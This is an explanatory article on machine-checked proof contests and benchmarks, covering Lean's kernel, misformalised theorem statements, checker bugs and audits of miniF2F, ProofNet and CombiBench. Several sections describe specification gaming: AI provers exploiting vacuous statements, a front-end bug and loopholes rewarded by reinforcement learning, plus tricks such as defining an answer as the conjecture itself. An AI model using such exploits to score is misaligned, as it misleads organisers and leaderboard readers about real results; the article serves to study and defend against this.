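# Specification gaming and checker bugs in proof contests scored by machine

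## What a proof contest checks and what it takes on trust

A machine-scored proof contest is a competition or benchmark in which a computer program, called a checker, accepts or rejects each entry instead of a human referee. An entry may be a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program together with a proof that it works, or the answer to a large logical puzzle. Such contests are not new, but AI systems now enter them, and these systems write far more formal proofs than anybody can read. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's model Claude produced in 11 days runs to 13 million lines, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes the platform that coordinated the work.

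With entries of that size, the checker's verdict is almost all an organiser has to go on. It is very strong evidence that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a checker cannot settle whether the contestant solved the problem the organiser had in mind.

### Three kinds of contest

In some contests, the organiser writes each theorem in the language of a proof assistant (a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks formally written proofs), and the contestant supplies the proof. SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* is a small example. Its problems concern magmas, which are sets with one binary operation and no further rules. Given two laws, the contestant has to decide whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. For instance, the law x = x * y implies x = x * x, because y can be x. Stage one required only a yes or no. Stage two requires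 a Lean certificate with every answer, either a proof of the implication or a finite magma that obeys the first law but not the second, so a correct guess alone no longer scores.

Other contests require a program and a proof that the program is correct. What the proof establishes depends on the specification, a formal description of what the program must do, usually conditions on its inputs and outputs. At VerifyThis (2026), a contest that has run almost every year since 2011, the organisers describe problems in plain language and pseudocode, and contestants write the specification, then the program, then the proof. The French laboratory LMF (2026), whose members won the main prize, reported that 24 teams took part in 2026. The VerifyThis (2026) call for participation lists completeness and elegance as criteria alongside correctness, so a checker's approval does not decide the winner by itself.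 AI benchmarks more often fix the specification in advance. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports that one collection of such tasks contains 12,504 specifications, 7,141 of them in Lean and the rest in the verification languages Dafny and Verus.

Other contests score SAT and SMT solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that can also include things like integers or arrays. A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check, because the solver can print its assignment and a small program can plug the values in. An "unsatisfiable" answer is much harder to check, because it means that every assignment fails. Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, entrants in the main track must therefore back such answers with a proof certificate,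 a record of the solver's reasoning that a simpler program can check, and one wrong certificate disqualifies the solver. SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) names the formally verified checkers that read these certificates.

Some solver contests are less strict. *PB'26 competition WBO* (PB Competition, 2026) warns that an answer of "unsatisfiable" in that contest "is not reliable", because the organisers check only that no other solver found a solution. Under the rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), any definite answer counts as correct when the right answer to a benchmark problem is unknown, but the organisers drop the problem if solvers with no recorded wrong answers disagree.

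### One theorem from problem to score

A toy theorem is enough to show the machinery. The informal problem: suppose a and b are both true; show that a is true, b is true, and a is true. In Lean, the organiser could write it like this (the example adapts one in Lean's *Tactics*, a tutorial chapter):

```
theorem toy (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := sorry
```

This line is the formal statement. `Prop` marks a and b as propositions. `ha : a` introduces `ha` as a proof of a, and `hb` is likewise a proof of b. The conclusion follows the last single colon, with ∧ meaning "and". `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. An organiser's challenge file consists of official statements like this one, with the proofs missing.

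The contestant replaces `sorry` with something like:

```
by
  apply And.intro
  · exact ha
  · exact And.intro hb ha
```

These lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof and not yet the proof. Lean's elaborator, the part that turns what the user typed into full formal terms, carries them out. The first tactic splits the goal into two smaller goals, a and b ∧ a. The next line closes the goal a with `ha`, and the last line builds b ∧ a out of `hb` and `ha`. What comes out is a proof term:

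```
fun a b ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

The term is a function that takes the two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a pair whose second half is another pair. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that makes the final decision, works out what the term proves. The inner pair proves b ∧ a, so the whole pair proves a ∧ (b ∧ a). This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If the contestant had swapped the two halves of the inner pair, the term would prove a ∧ (a ∧ b), and the kernel would reject it, although any human grader would accept it.

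The kernel never reads the tactics. Lean's tutorial illustrates this with its own version of the theorem, where a longer and a shorter script produce exactly the same term.

In the last step, a script around the proof assistant reads the verdict, records a pass or a fail, and adds up the passes. Lean gives a warning for `sorry`, not an error, so a script that checks only whether the file compiled would award a point for an empty proof. *zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) describes a stricter setup for testing AI models on 297 unsolved conjectures that turns warnings into errors, bans 19 words including `sorry`, and lists the assumptions behind each proof.

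### Why a small kernel is enough, up to a point

Checking a proof only requires confirming that each step follows one of a few fixed rules, even though finding the proof can take any amount of guesswork, heuristics and computing. Proof assistants rely on this difference. Lean's tactics, its libraries and any AI model that wrote the script may be full of mistakes, but those mistakes don't matter if the kernel rejects the bad terms they produce.

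Logicians call the underlying requirement the de Bruijn criterion. The definition by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, quoted in Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), says that a proof may take up several megabytes, but the program that verifies it can be small, and anyone who doubts a result can run their own checker. The doubter then has to trust the logic and their own program, but not the prover, the proof assistant's developers or the contestant. This is a realistic option for Lean. Its official kernel is in C++, and Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* notes that independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself. Writing another is "not an afternoon project", according to ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write one.

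Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF system, whose design Paulson explains, got a small trusted core in another way. It kept only theorems, not proofs, because proofs filled the memory of 1970s computers. Its programming language allowed theorems to be created only by applying the rules of inference. This protects against faulty tactics just as well, but it leaves no proof object for a contest organiser or other outsider to check, so they have to trust the kernel that was running at the time.

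The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted result to be right. Appel, Michael and colleagues, who worked on proofs that machine code is safe to run, list three parts of theirs in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*: the logic, the checker, and the "safety predicate", the formal definition of what the proofs are supposed to establish. The specification must therefore be trusted as well as the checker. ammkrn adds the hardware and the operating system to the logic and the checker, since any of these could in principle misreport the result.

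An organiser can avoid trusting whatever searched for a proof only if the kernel runs where the contestant's code cannot reach it. Lean lets a submission include metaprograms, code that runs while Lean builds the proof and that can construct or alter formal terms. In theory metaprograms need no trust, since they only produce terms for the kernel to check. But when the judge simply opens a contestant's file in Lean, the contestant's code runs in the same process as the kernel and can interfere with more than the proof. As ammkrn explains, metaprograms need no trust when someone exports the proof from Lean and checks it in a separate program. Without that step, users also trust the parser, the elaborator and the rest of Lean outside the kernel.

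### Where a pass can mislead

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the same steps from informal problem to reported score and notes that the kernel gives mathematical certainty at only one of them. Errors can enter before or after that step.

No later check can repair a faulty theorem statement. If the organiser of the toy theorem had accidentally added the assumption that a is false, the assumptions would contradict each other, and a contestant could prove any conclusion, including 1 = 2. A statement whose assumptions can never all hold is called vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a vacuous statement with a trivial proof in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems.

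A contestant who exploits such a slip is engaged in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a formal goal or scoring rule while missing its purpose. This can work even when the assumptions are not contradictory. kirancodes's *Who Watches the Watchers* quotes a central theorem about a compression program verified in Lean, which guarantees that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. But the theorem puts no limit on the size of the compressed file, so a "compressor" that made every file slightly longer could satisfy it too. If a contest tested only that theorem, the useless program would win a point even though every part of the judge worked as designed. Gaming also doesn't require bad faith. A search procedure that looks for anything the checker accepts will sometimes find a solution that misses the purpose before it finds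 one that serves it.

A proof may also depend on axioms, which are statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard ones. If contestants may add their own, they can declare the theorem itself as an axiom and cite it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a subtler case. Lean's list of axioms for a bogus proof has one extra entry, which shows that the proof relies on the output of compiled code and not on the kernel's own computation.

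The checker can also have a soundness bug, a fault that makes a checker or solver accept something false. The worst outcome is an accepted proof of a contradiction, called a proof of False. Every other statement follows from a contradiction, so a contestant who has such a proof can "solve" the entire problem set. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that a malicious metaprogram could have used to prove False.

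The last thing a contest takes on trust is its scoring system, meaning the scripts and the machine they run on. If a script misinterprets what the proof assistant did, the results table can show a pass for an invalid proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of the proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug that made Lean's front end report success for theorems the kernel had never properly checked.

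### Honest and malicious submissions

How much of this an organiser has to worry about depends on who is submitting. In their reference manual, Lean's developers distinguish honest submissions from malicious ones. An honest submission is meant to be a valid proof. It may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, but no code that plainly serves to get around the system. A malicious submission is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. For honest work, the check marks that Lean's editor displays beside a finished theorem are enough in everyday use. For anything possibly malicious, the developers recommend comparator, a tool that builds the submission in isolation and compares it with the official statement. They list proof marketplaces and high-reward proof competitions among the high-risk cases.

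The manual also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. It gives no argument for this, but such proofs can exploit a checker even if the model means no harm. Developers train many provers by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model whenever the checker accepts its output, so training strengthens an accepted trick just as it would a real proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that such provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three faulty DeepSeek proofs and one bug do not establish so broad a claim, but they show that a file can exploit a bug without anyone having planned an attack. Treating these proofs as malicious guards against such accidents, because a judge that can withstand deliberate cheating will withstand them too.

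Unreviewed code needs the stricter checks, but someone who has read the code and found no tricks in it can go back to the lighter ones. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so large AI-written proofs normally have to be treated as possibly malicious. Attitudes have changed accordingly. In 2022 Paulson considered whether a contractor might tamper with how a proof assistant displays its formulas, and wrote that guarding against such things "smacks of paranoia". Comparator now has an option called `--paranoid`, which its manual recommends switching on whenever a submission might be malicious.

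### Who relies on the verdict

Public leaderboards rely on machine checking of proofs. Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalisation accepts solutions from anyone and verifies them automatically with comparator. Companies also use benchmark results to advertise. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* presents the firm's system through its performance on PutnamBench, a set of Lean translations of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. Organisers of research challenges want to referee less by hand. The Ramanujan Machine challenge of 2026, on formulas for mathematical constants, ranked formal proofs first among the kinds of solution it would accept, partly to avoid having to verify an overwhelming number of arguments manually. Bounties make checker errors more serious, since a false proof can then collect money. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) listed bounties and AI-generated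 proofs as adversarial situations that call for a stronger checker. New mathematical results are now released with machine-checked proofs too. The 2026 news log of Lean (2026) includes results related to the Riemann zeta function, with Lean proofs that pass comparator.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, defends this reliance as a division of labour in which the machine checks the long proof and a human checks that the short statement means what it should. This works very well for Fermat's Last Theorem, where a human reads one short statement and the machine checks millions of lines of proof. It works less well as the number of statements grows. Someone has to read all 5,560 problems in FormalMath, one of the benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited.

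## Writing and auditing the theorem statements

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended problem is slow. Lean accepts any statement that type-checks, and a wrong one may differ from the right one only in whether a range starts at 0 or 1. Lean users call a formal statement that doesn't match the intended problem a misformalisation. Boris Alexeev, who has used AI to formalise solutions to about ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, thinks misformalisation is the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Alexeev wrote this in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened.

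*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a growing collection of research problems in Lean, many of them open. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2 October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several.

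### How a statement goes wrong

Contradictory assumptions do the most damage because they make a statement vacuous. Some contradictions are less obvious than assuming both x < 0 and x > 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a problem about positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, where aₙ₊₁ is another name for a₁. The Lean version put all n + 1 numbers in one list and assumed both that the list was strictly increasing and that its last entry equalled its first, which is impossible for a list of two or more numbers.

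The vacuous statement in the early version of CombiBench, which its maintainers have since corrected, is a subtler case. The problem comes from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad and concerns an endless repeating word W in the letters a and b. Its shortest period is N, which is greater than 2ⁿ, and the contestant has to show that at least n finite words have a certain property. To express that N is the shortest period, the Lean version made two assumptions, which look like this in simplified form:

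```
(h1 : Periodic W N)
(h2 : ∀ M < N, ¬ Periodic W M)
```

The second line means that no number M below N is a period of W. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0 is a period of every word, since shifting a word by no letters leaves it unchanged. N is at least 3, so `h2` covers the case M = 0 and is therefore false for every word. The proof that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print applies `h2` to 0 and derives the conclusion from the resulting contradiction, without using any combinatorics. Changing the condition to 0 < M < N fixes the error.

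Including zero also causes an error in a problem from FormalMath, which ranges from school to undergraduate level. In the problem, the terms a_d of a sequence, taken over all divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ for every positive n, and the contestant must show that n divides aₙ. The Lean version assumes that the sum is 2ⁿ for every natural n, including 0. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum for n = 0 is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies the assumption, so the theorem is vacuous.

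A missing assumption makes a theorem harder to prove, and often false, because assumptions are what the contestant may use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier, but this is only true of conditions missing from the conclusion. In a 1991 Asian Pacific olympiad problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is marked red, and the contestant must show that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early version of CombiBench did not require the points to be distinct. Its theorem is false because if all 997 points coincide, there is only one red point.

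In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, the Lean statement of one textbook exercise omits two conditions from the conclusion. The exercise is to prove that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup in which the order of every element is a power of p.) The Lean statement requires a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some number p, but does not require p to be prime or to divide 312. A contestant can therefore choose p = 1. The identity is the only element whose order is a power of 1, and the subgroup containing only the identity is always normal.

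An extra assumption also makes a theorem easier. Suppose the problem is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the organiser accidentally adds the assumption that the two numbers are equal. If both numbers are a, their sum is 2a, which is even whether or not a is odd. The proof is valid, but it covers only that special case of the original claim.

Some formal statements omit part of the original problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad has two parts: prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and determine when equality holds. Several versions in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 olympiad-style problems, contain only the inequality. A version by the company Harmonic adds that equality holds exactly when all three sides are equal. Problem 6 of 1981 defines a function f step by step and requires the value of f(4, 1981). The miniF2F statement requires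 only a proof of a formula that links each value f(4, y + 1) to the one before it, which is a big step towards the answer.

The wrong number type can change what ordinary arithmetic means. For example, the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5. But if Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, division discards the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is also 0 until n reaches 9. The statement that the answer is 5 is then false, and a contestant could prove that it is 9.

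Subtraction of natural numbers has a similar trap. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so where mathematicians would leave a result undefined or would need negative numbers, Lean's libraries supply a default. In the natural numbers, 2 - 3 = 0. Division by zero also returns 0, as does the real square root of -1. The usual identity n - 5 + 5 = n therefore doesn't hold for every natural number n. It fails at n = 3, because 3 - 5 is 0 and 0 + 5 is 5.

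Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a false theorem statement in a FormalMath problem that compares two sets of positive whole numbers. M contains the numbers a² + 1, and N contains the numbers b² - 4b + 5, with a and b positive. In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains everything in M and one more number, which is what the contestant has to prove. In Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, b² - 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. The theorem is then false because M contains 2 and N does not.

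The division convention can also make an impossible problem easy. No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 does. These defaults rarely cause trouble inside proofs, since the kernel checks every step by the same rules, but they are riskier in statements, where people read the symbols with their usual meaning.

Sometimes the original problem is wrong before anyone translates it into Lean. In one problem from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from DeepSeek, the whole-number solutions of x² + y² - 1 = 4xy are supposedly given by x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y - 2x. The solution x = 1, y = 4 is a counterexample, because it has u = 2 and 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula has x and u swapped. The Lean version adds another error by never defining u. Research papers contain such errors too. When Browning and colleagues formalised the main theorems of 50 papers from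 the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, an AI audit showed that seven of the papers had left out assumptions without which the theorem is false. Most of these omissions were trivial. In one paper, a bound contains the logarithm of a quantity that the printed theorem allows to be 1, which makes the bound 0 and the inequality impossible.

### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025 Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 124, which had been considered open for almost 30 years. The problem concerns a set of bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d - 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to exactly 1. Each base has its own list of numbers, those whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of numbers from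 these lists, with at most one from each.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the problem's page in Formal Conjectures, now lists two versions. Aristotle solved the one above. The other, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, also requires the number taken from base d to be a multiple of dᵏ, where k is a fixed positive whole number. Its last k digits in that base must therefore be 0, which leaves far fewer numbers to build sums from. This version also needs the assumption that the bases have no common factor greater than 1. If all of them were even, for instance, no sum could be odd.

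Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the episode as a misformalisation, in which the AI exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős problems website, gave a more careful account in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion opened by Nguyễn (2025). Bloom confirmed that the proof settles a question Erdős did pose, in two obscure problem collections of 1997. That question turned out to be about as hard as a competition problem, and the solution appears to contribute nothing to the 1996 version. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had meant the harder question in 1997 and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation.

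If Bloom is right, a word-by-word comparison of the Lean statement with the 1997 text would have found nothing wrong. An organiser who takes problems from the literature also has to compare the sources with each other, preferably back to the earliest. Within an hour of the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a co-author of the *Annals* dataset, asked for a check of the statement, and he soon added that the solution was very short. A short proof of an old open problem is a good reason to reread the statement, but it doesn't by itself show that the statement is wrong, since some old problems are open only because nobody has tried them.

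AI provers have since exposed other faults in the same collection. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention missing assumptions in Problem 56 and a condition in Problem 480 that required m to be nonzero instead of n.

### When the contestant supplies the answer

Many problems start with "find" or "determine", so the organiser can't write the full theorem without revealing the answer. Some benchmarks include the answer anyway. In one Putnam competition problem, contestants must count certain pairs of polynomials, but the Lean statement given to DeepSeek's prover already contained the answer, 2ⁿ⁺¹, so the prover only had to prove it.

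The alternative is a definition hole, a definition in the challenge file that the contestant has to complete. Lean's *Comparator*, the documentation of the comparator tool, has a simple example in which the contestant chooses a number called `large` and proves that 37 < `large`. Setting it to 38 works, and nobody could object. The documentation's other example is about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about where a certain function takes the value zero. With one name shortened, the challenge is:

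```
def answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

The organiser wants the contestant to set `answer` to True or False and then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it, which amounts to settling the question. But `answer` can be any proposition, so a contestant can write this instead:

```
def answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
```

The theorem is now that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, which takes one step to prove. Comparator's guarantees for definition holes all hold here, since the name and type of the completed definition match, the kernel accepts everything, and the solution uses only permitted axioms. Lean's developers therefore insist that an additional verifier, possibly a human, always check solutions to such challenges.

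The same trick works on nearly any "find all" problem. If the task is to find every n with some property, the contestant can define the answer as the set of all n with that property. A rule requiring an explicit answer is hard to enforce by machine, because there is no agreed definition of "explicit" to program. The AI company Axiom Math's checker leaves the form of the answer unchecked for this reason, and its documentation, *verify_proof*, suggests that what counts as a closed form may be a philosophical question. An organiser could accept only the literal words True and False for yes-or-no questions, but a person has to look at answers that are formulas or sets.

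Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmarks, avoids the difficulty in a benchmark of Erdős problems by making each conjecture a complete Lean statement. The model has to prove the statement or its negation, so there is no answer to fill in. This works well for conjectures, but it makes faults in the statement more harmful. If a mistake makes a statement false, nobody can score on it in a contest that accepts only proofs, but where disproofs also count, a contestant can score by disproving it. For example, n - 5 + 5 = n fails for the natural number n = 3, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero.

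For a disproof of a "find the answer" problem, Axiom Math's checker requires a proof that every possible answer fails, not just one candidate. The checker also treats each theorem in the file separately, so a problem split over several theorems can end up with a negation that nobody intended.

### Auditing the statements before launch

The easiest precaution is to add the line `set_option autoImplicit false`. By default, Lean may automatically add an undeclared symbol in a statement as a new variable. Suppose the toy theorem from the previous section, whose conclusion is a ∧ b ∧ a, has a typo and ends in c instead. Lean adds c as another arbitrary proposition and the file compiles, but the contestant now has to prove c, about which the theorem assumes nothing. With autoImplicit off, Lean reports an error at the undeclared c. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend this setting particularly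 for statements that a language model has written, because the error otherwise surfaces only when somebody tries to prove the theorem. Axiom Math's checker includes it in a group of options that the user has to switch on.

The next step is to look for counterexamples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a tool that tries small values, such as the integers from -10 to 10. Any value that satisfies the assumptions but not the conclusion proves the statement false. This kind of search finds n = 3 at once. It would also catch one of their other examples, which concerns the value of t² - 12t + 180 for t from 1 to 6. The true value at t = 2 is 160, but in Lean's natural numbers t² - 12t is 0 throughout that range, so the result is always 180.

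Their tool also checks each subtraction, division and square root in a statement by trying to prove from the assumptions that the operation is safe. For a - b, it tries to prove that b is at most a. If it can't, it issues a warning. A warning can be wrong, since the safety condition may be inside a definition where the tool doesn't detect it. The researchers checked 55 warnings by hand and judged 42 of them real.

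*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) converts Lean statements about real or complex functions into numerical programs and compares the two sides at sample points. Among 400 graduate-level problems with human labels, this check flagged 41 statements that the dataset listed as correct, and expert review found a real defect in every one. Most of the defects were in the source problem, not its translation into Lean. One problem claimed that a single constant C bounds a certain error by C|z|ᵐ⁺¹ for every m and every z in the unit disk. For the exponential function and m = 1, the error is |z|, and no constant C keeps |z| below C|z|² as z approaches 0. Every language model tested had passed this statement, which was the right verdict if the only question was whether the Lean matched the text.

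Sampling can't handle most limits and infinite sums, and it can easily miss a formula that fails only at a few isolated points. It also can't detect a domain that is too narrow, because a formula that is true on the full domain is also true on part of it. To find less obvious failures, an organiser can also run an AI prover on the negation of each statement. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, includes a probe of this kind in its audit of published prover results.

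If a theorem's assumptions can never all hold, no search will find a counterexample to it. The CombiBench theorem has no counterexample because no word satisfies its assumptions. The auditor therefore has to try separately to prove a contradiction from the assumptions alone. Lean's automatic tactics do this quickly for clashes like x < 0 and x > 0, but they can't find a contradiction that takes substantial mathematics to derive.

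Mei and Douglas found a theorem statement with contradictory assumptions while formalising a reference work on special functions. The source lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in one quarter of the complex plane, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because the zeros in that quarter have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none of them has the smallest real part. Every language model in their comparison accepted the statement as faithful. They caught the fault after the proof was finished, by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiling the same proof again. The proof still worked, so it must have relied on a contradiction in the assumptions.

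This test needs a finished proof, which an organiser doesn't have before launch. But an organiser can run it on every winning entry, and it requires only a second compilation. It raises false alarms, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than disqualification.

Sanity lemmas are small theorems that the organiser proves to test whether the definitions and assumptions behave as they should. The most useful one gives a single example that satisfies all the assumptions at once. This proves that the assumptions are consistent, which a failed search for a contradiction cannot do. For the CombiBench problem, take n = 1 and the word that repeats aab for ever, whose shortest period is 3. An organiser who tried to prove in Lean that this word meets the assumptions would get stuck at M = 0 and find the fault in minutes. Other lemmas can check that a new definition gives the right result in familiar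 cases, or that a special case of the theorem agrees with the known result. Browning and colleagues instructed their AI auditors to test special cases and to look for any easy proof or disproof, since either would suggest a misformalisation.

### Language models and experts

Mechanical checks can't compare a theorem statement with the original problem in English. Language models can, but their reports need to be checked for false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave several models 92 problems with known labels and asked a separate question about each of six kinds of error. In the table below, recall is the share of real errors that a model flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

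| Model | Recall | Precision | Cost for 92 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.24 | $6.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.20 | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.30 | $13.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.23 | $3.49 |
| Gemini Flash with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.30 | $8.38 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.80 | 0.28 | $0.48 |

The models found most of the errors, but at least seven in ten of their flags were wrong. That rate probably makes them look worse than they are. The instructions told each model to answer "no" if the statement had an error of a different kind from the one in question, so a model that noticed a real error but assigned it to the wrong kind scored a false alarm. The test is also small, and the researchers chose the problems because somebody had already reported or repaired errors in them.

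Newer models do much better on a simpler question. Mei and Douglas asked for one overall verdict on each of 367 ProofNet statements, 204 of them faulty. From their counts, GPT-5.5 on its own caught 178 of the 204 and wrongly flagged 13 of the 163 good ones, which gives a recall of 0.87, as before, but a precision of 0.93. The two precision figures are not strictly comparable, because a flag is more likely to be right when more than half of the statements are faulty. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the statements in batches of 16, it missed 38 faults instead of 26, so it is better to submit them one at a time.

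They also tried a less direct method. One model reads only the Lean code, without comments, and translates it back into plain English. Another compares the result with the original problem. The translator never sees the problem, so it can't read the intended meaning into the code. Together with a direct reading and the mechanical checks, this caught 190 of the 204 faulty ProofNet statements but also raised 24 false alarms. An organiser should probably accept the false alarms, since each takes an expert only a few minutes to check and a missed fault can cost a prize.

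Experts also miss errors. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing their 50 *Annals* statements by hand, and a team with experience in both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviewed each one in depth. They then ran Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again over every file. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations, on top of the seven papers with missing assumptions. The team checked each finding and fixed the faults before release. By early October, contestants had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems, and nobody had found another misformalisation. Trying to prove a statement tends to expose errors in it, so this is fairly good evidence that the combined audit worked.

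Experts are still needed for questions that the text doesn't answer. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how much some fields leave unstated. A paper may refer to "the" Fourier transform or to a solution of a differential equation, though each term has several precise meanings and only specialists know which one the author assumes. When the team couldn't tell which meaning was intended, they wrote to the authors, because neither a person nor a machine could have settled it by comparing the Lean with the paper.

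Organisers can make an expert's job easier by choosing problems that Mathlib can already express, because the expert must also audit every new definition. A theorem can be wrong because of a definition that appears nowhere in its text. Mathlib contained every definition needed for 36 of the 50 *Annals* theorems.

### What audits have found in existing benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their mechanical checks over five widely used benchmarks in 13 variants, about 10,000 statements in all. They got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about arithmetic that might go wrong, and the variants include copies of the same problems, so nobody should read this as 4,833 broken theorems. For 398 findings the tools produced machine-checked evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or a contradiction. (One sentence in the paper has 399, but the column in its table adds up to 398.)

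More than half of the 398 certified faults, 208, come from the single ProverBench variant, where the checker flagged 199 axioms in the problem files. These axioms are serious faults, but not mistranslations. Outside ProverBench, the tools certified 190 faults, 141 of them in the full FormalMath collection.

Mechanical checks find only a small part of what is wrong. In the original ProofNet, they certified five faults among 371 statements. Poiroux (2024), in *ProofNet fix*, estimated that over a quarter of the benchmark's pairs of problem and formal statement were inaccurate, and later helped produce a corrected version, ProofNet#. *Ground False*, a 2026 audit that used Lean, a language model and human reviewers, found that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements were false and another 100 did not match the original problem, together 56% of the benchmark. Differences between copies of ProofNet may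 explain some of the gap between five and 104, but hardly most of it. An organiser who gets a clean report from an automatic checker can therefore conclude only that the easy faults are gone.

The same audit covered six other benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60% of the statements in each were unfaithful, depending mainly on how carefully the curators had worked. The audit also produced ProofNet-Verified, a repaired version of ProofNet. Mei and Douglas still found two more defects in statements the auditors had passed.

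miniF2F has its own history of repairs. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) tested AI systems on the whole task of an olympiad contestant, who reads a problem in English, formalises it and proves it, with credit only if the proof matches the original problem. Published results were 97% for formalising and 69% for proving. If the two skills were independent, about 67% of the problems should come out right. The best combination managed about 36%, and much of the shortfall came from formal statements that didn't match the English ones. The researchers released corrected statements as miniF2F-v2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues later certified eight faults in each of its two variants and none in Harmonic's version. At least five versions of the benchmark are in wide use, and papers often don't specify which one they tested, so a published miniF2F score may not be comparable with any other.

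### How faults change the scores

False theorem statements lower provers' scores. To measure the effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written. Neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so some of the original failures were due to the statements rather than the provers. The test does not show how far off any benchmark's score is, because it used small models and a few problems chosen for being faulty. In ProofNet, the 104 false statements limit even a perfect prover to a score of 72%.

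Theorem statements that are too weak raise provers' scores. When the same researchers tested provers on ProofNet#, where human editors had strengthened many of the weak statements, pass rates fell. The researchers give no figures for the drop.

Both effects can occur in one benchmark and hide each other. Suppose that 80 of 100 problems are sound, and that slips have made 10 of the others impossible and 10 trivial. A prover that can solve half of the sound problems gets 40 of those and the 10 trivial ones, so it scores 50%, which matches its success rate on the sound problems. A prover that can solve a quarter of the sound problems scores 30% instead of 25%, and one that can solve all of them scores 90% instead of 100%. The gap between these two provers shrinks from 75 points to 60, and this can't be detected from the total scores alone.

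In a contest with prizes, the ranking matters more than the average scores, so a few trivial statements can do more harm than many impossible ones. Every contestant loses the same point on an impossible problem, but the point for a vacuous one goes to whoever first notices the contradiction in its hypotheses. A strong AI prover may find that contradiction without anyone having looked for it.

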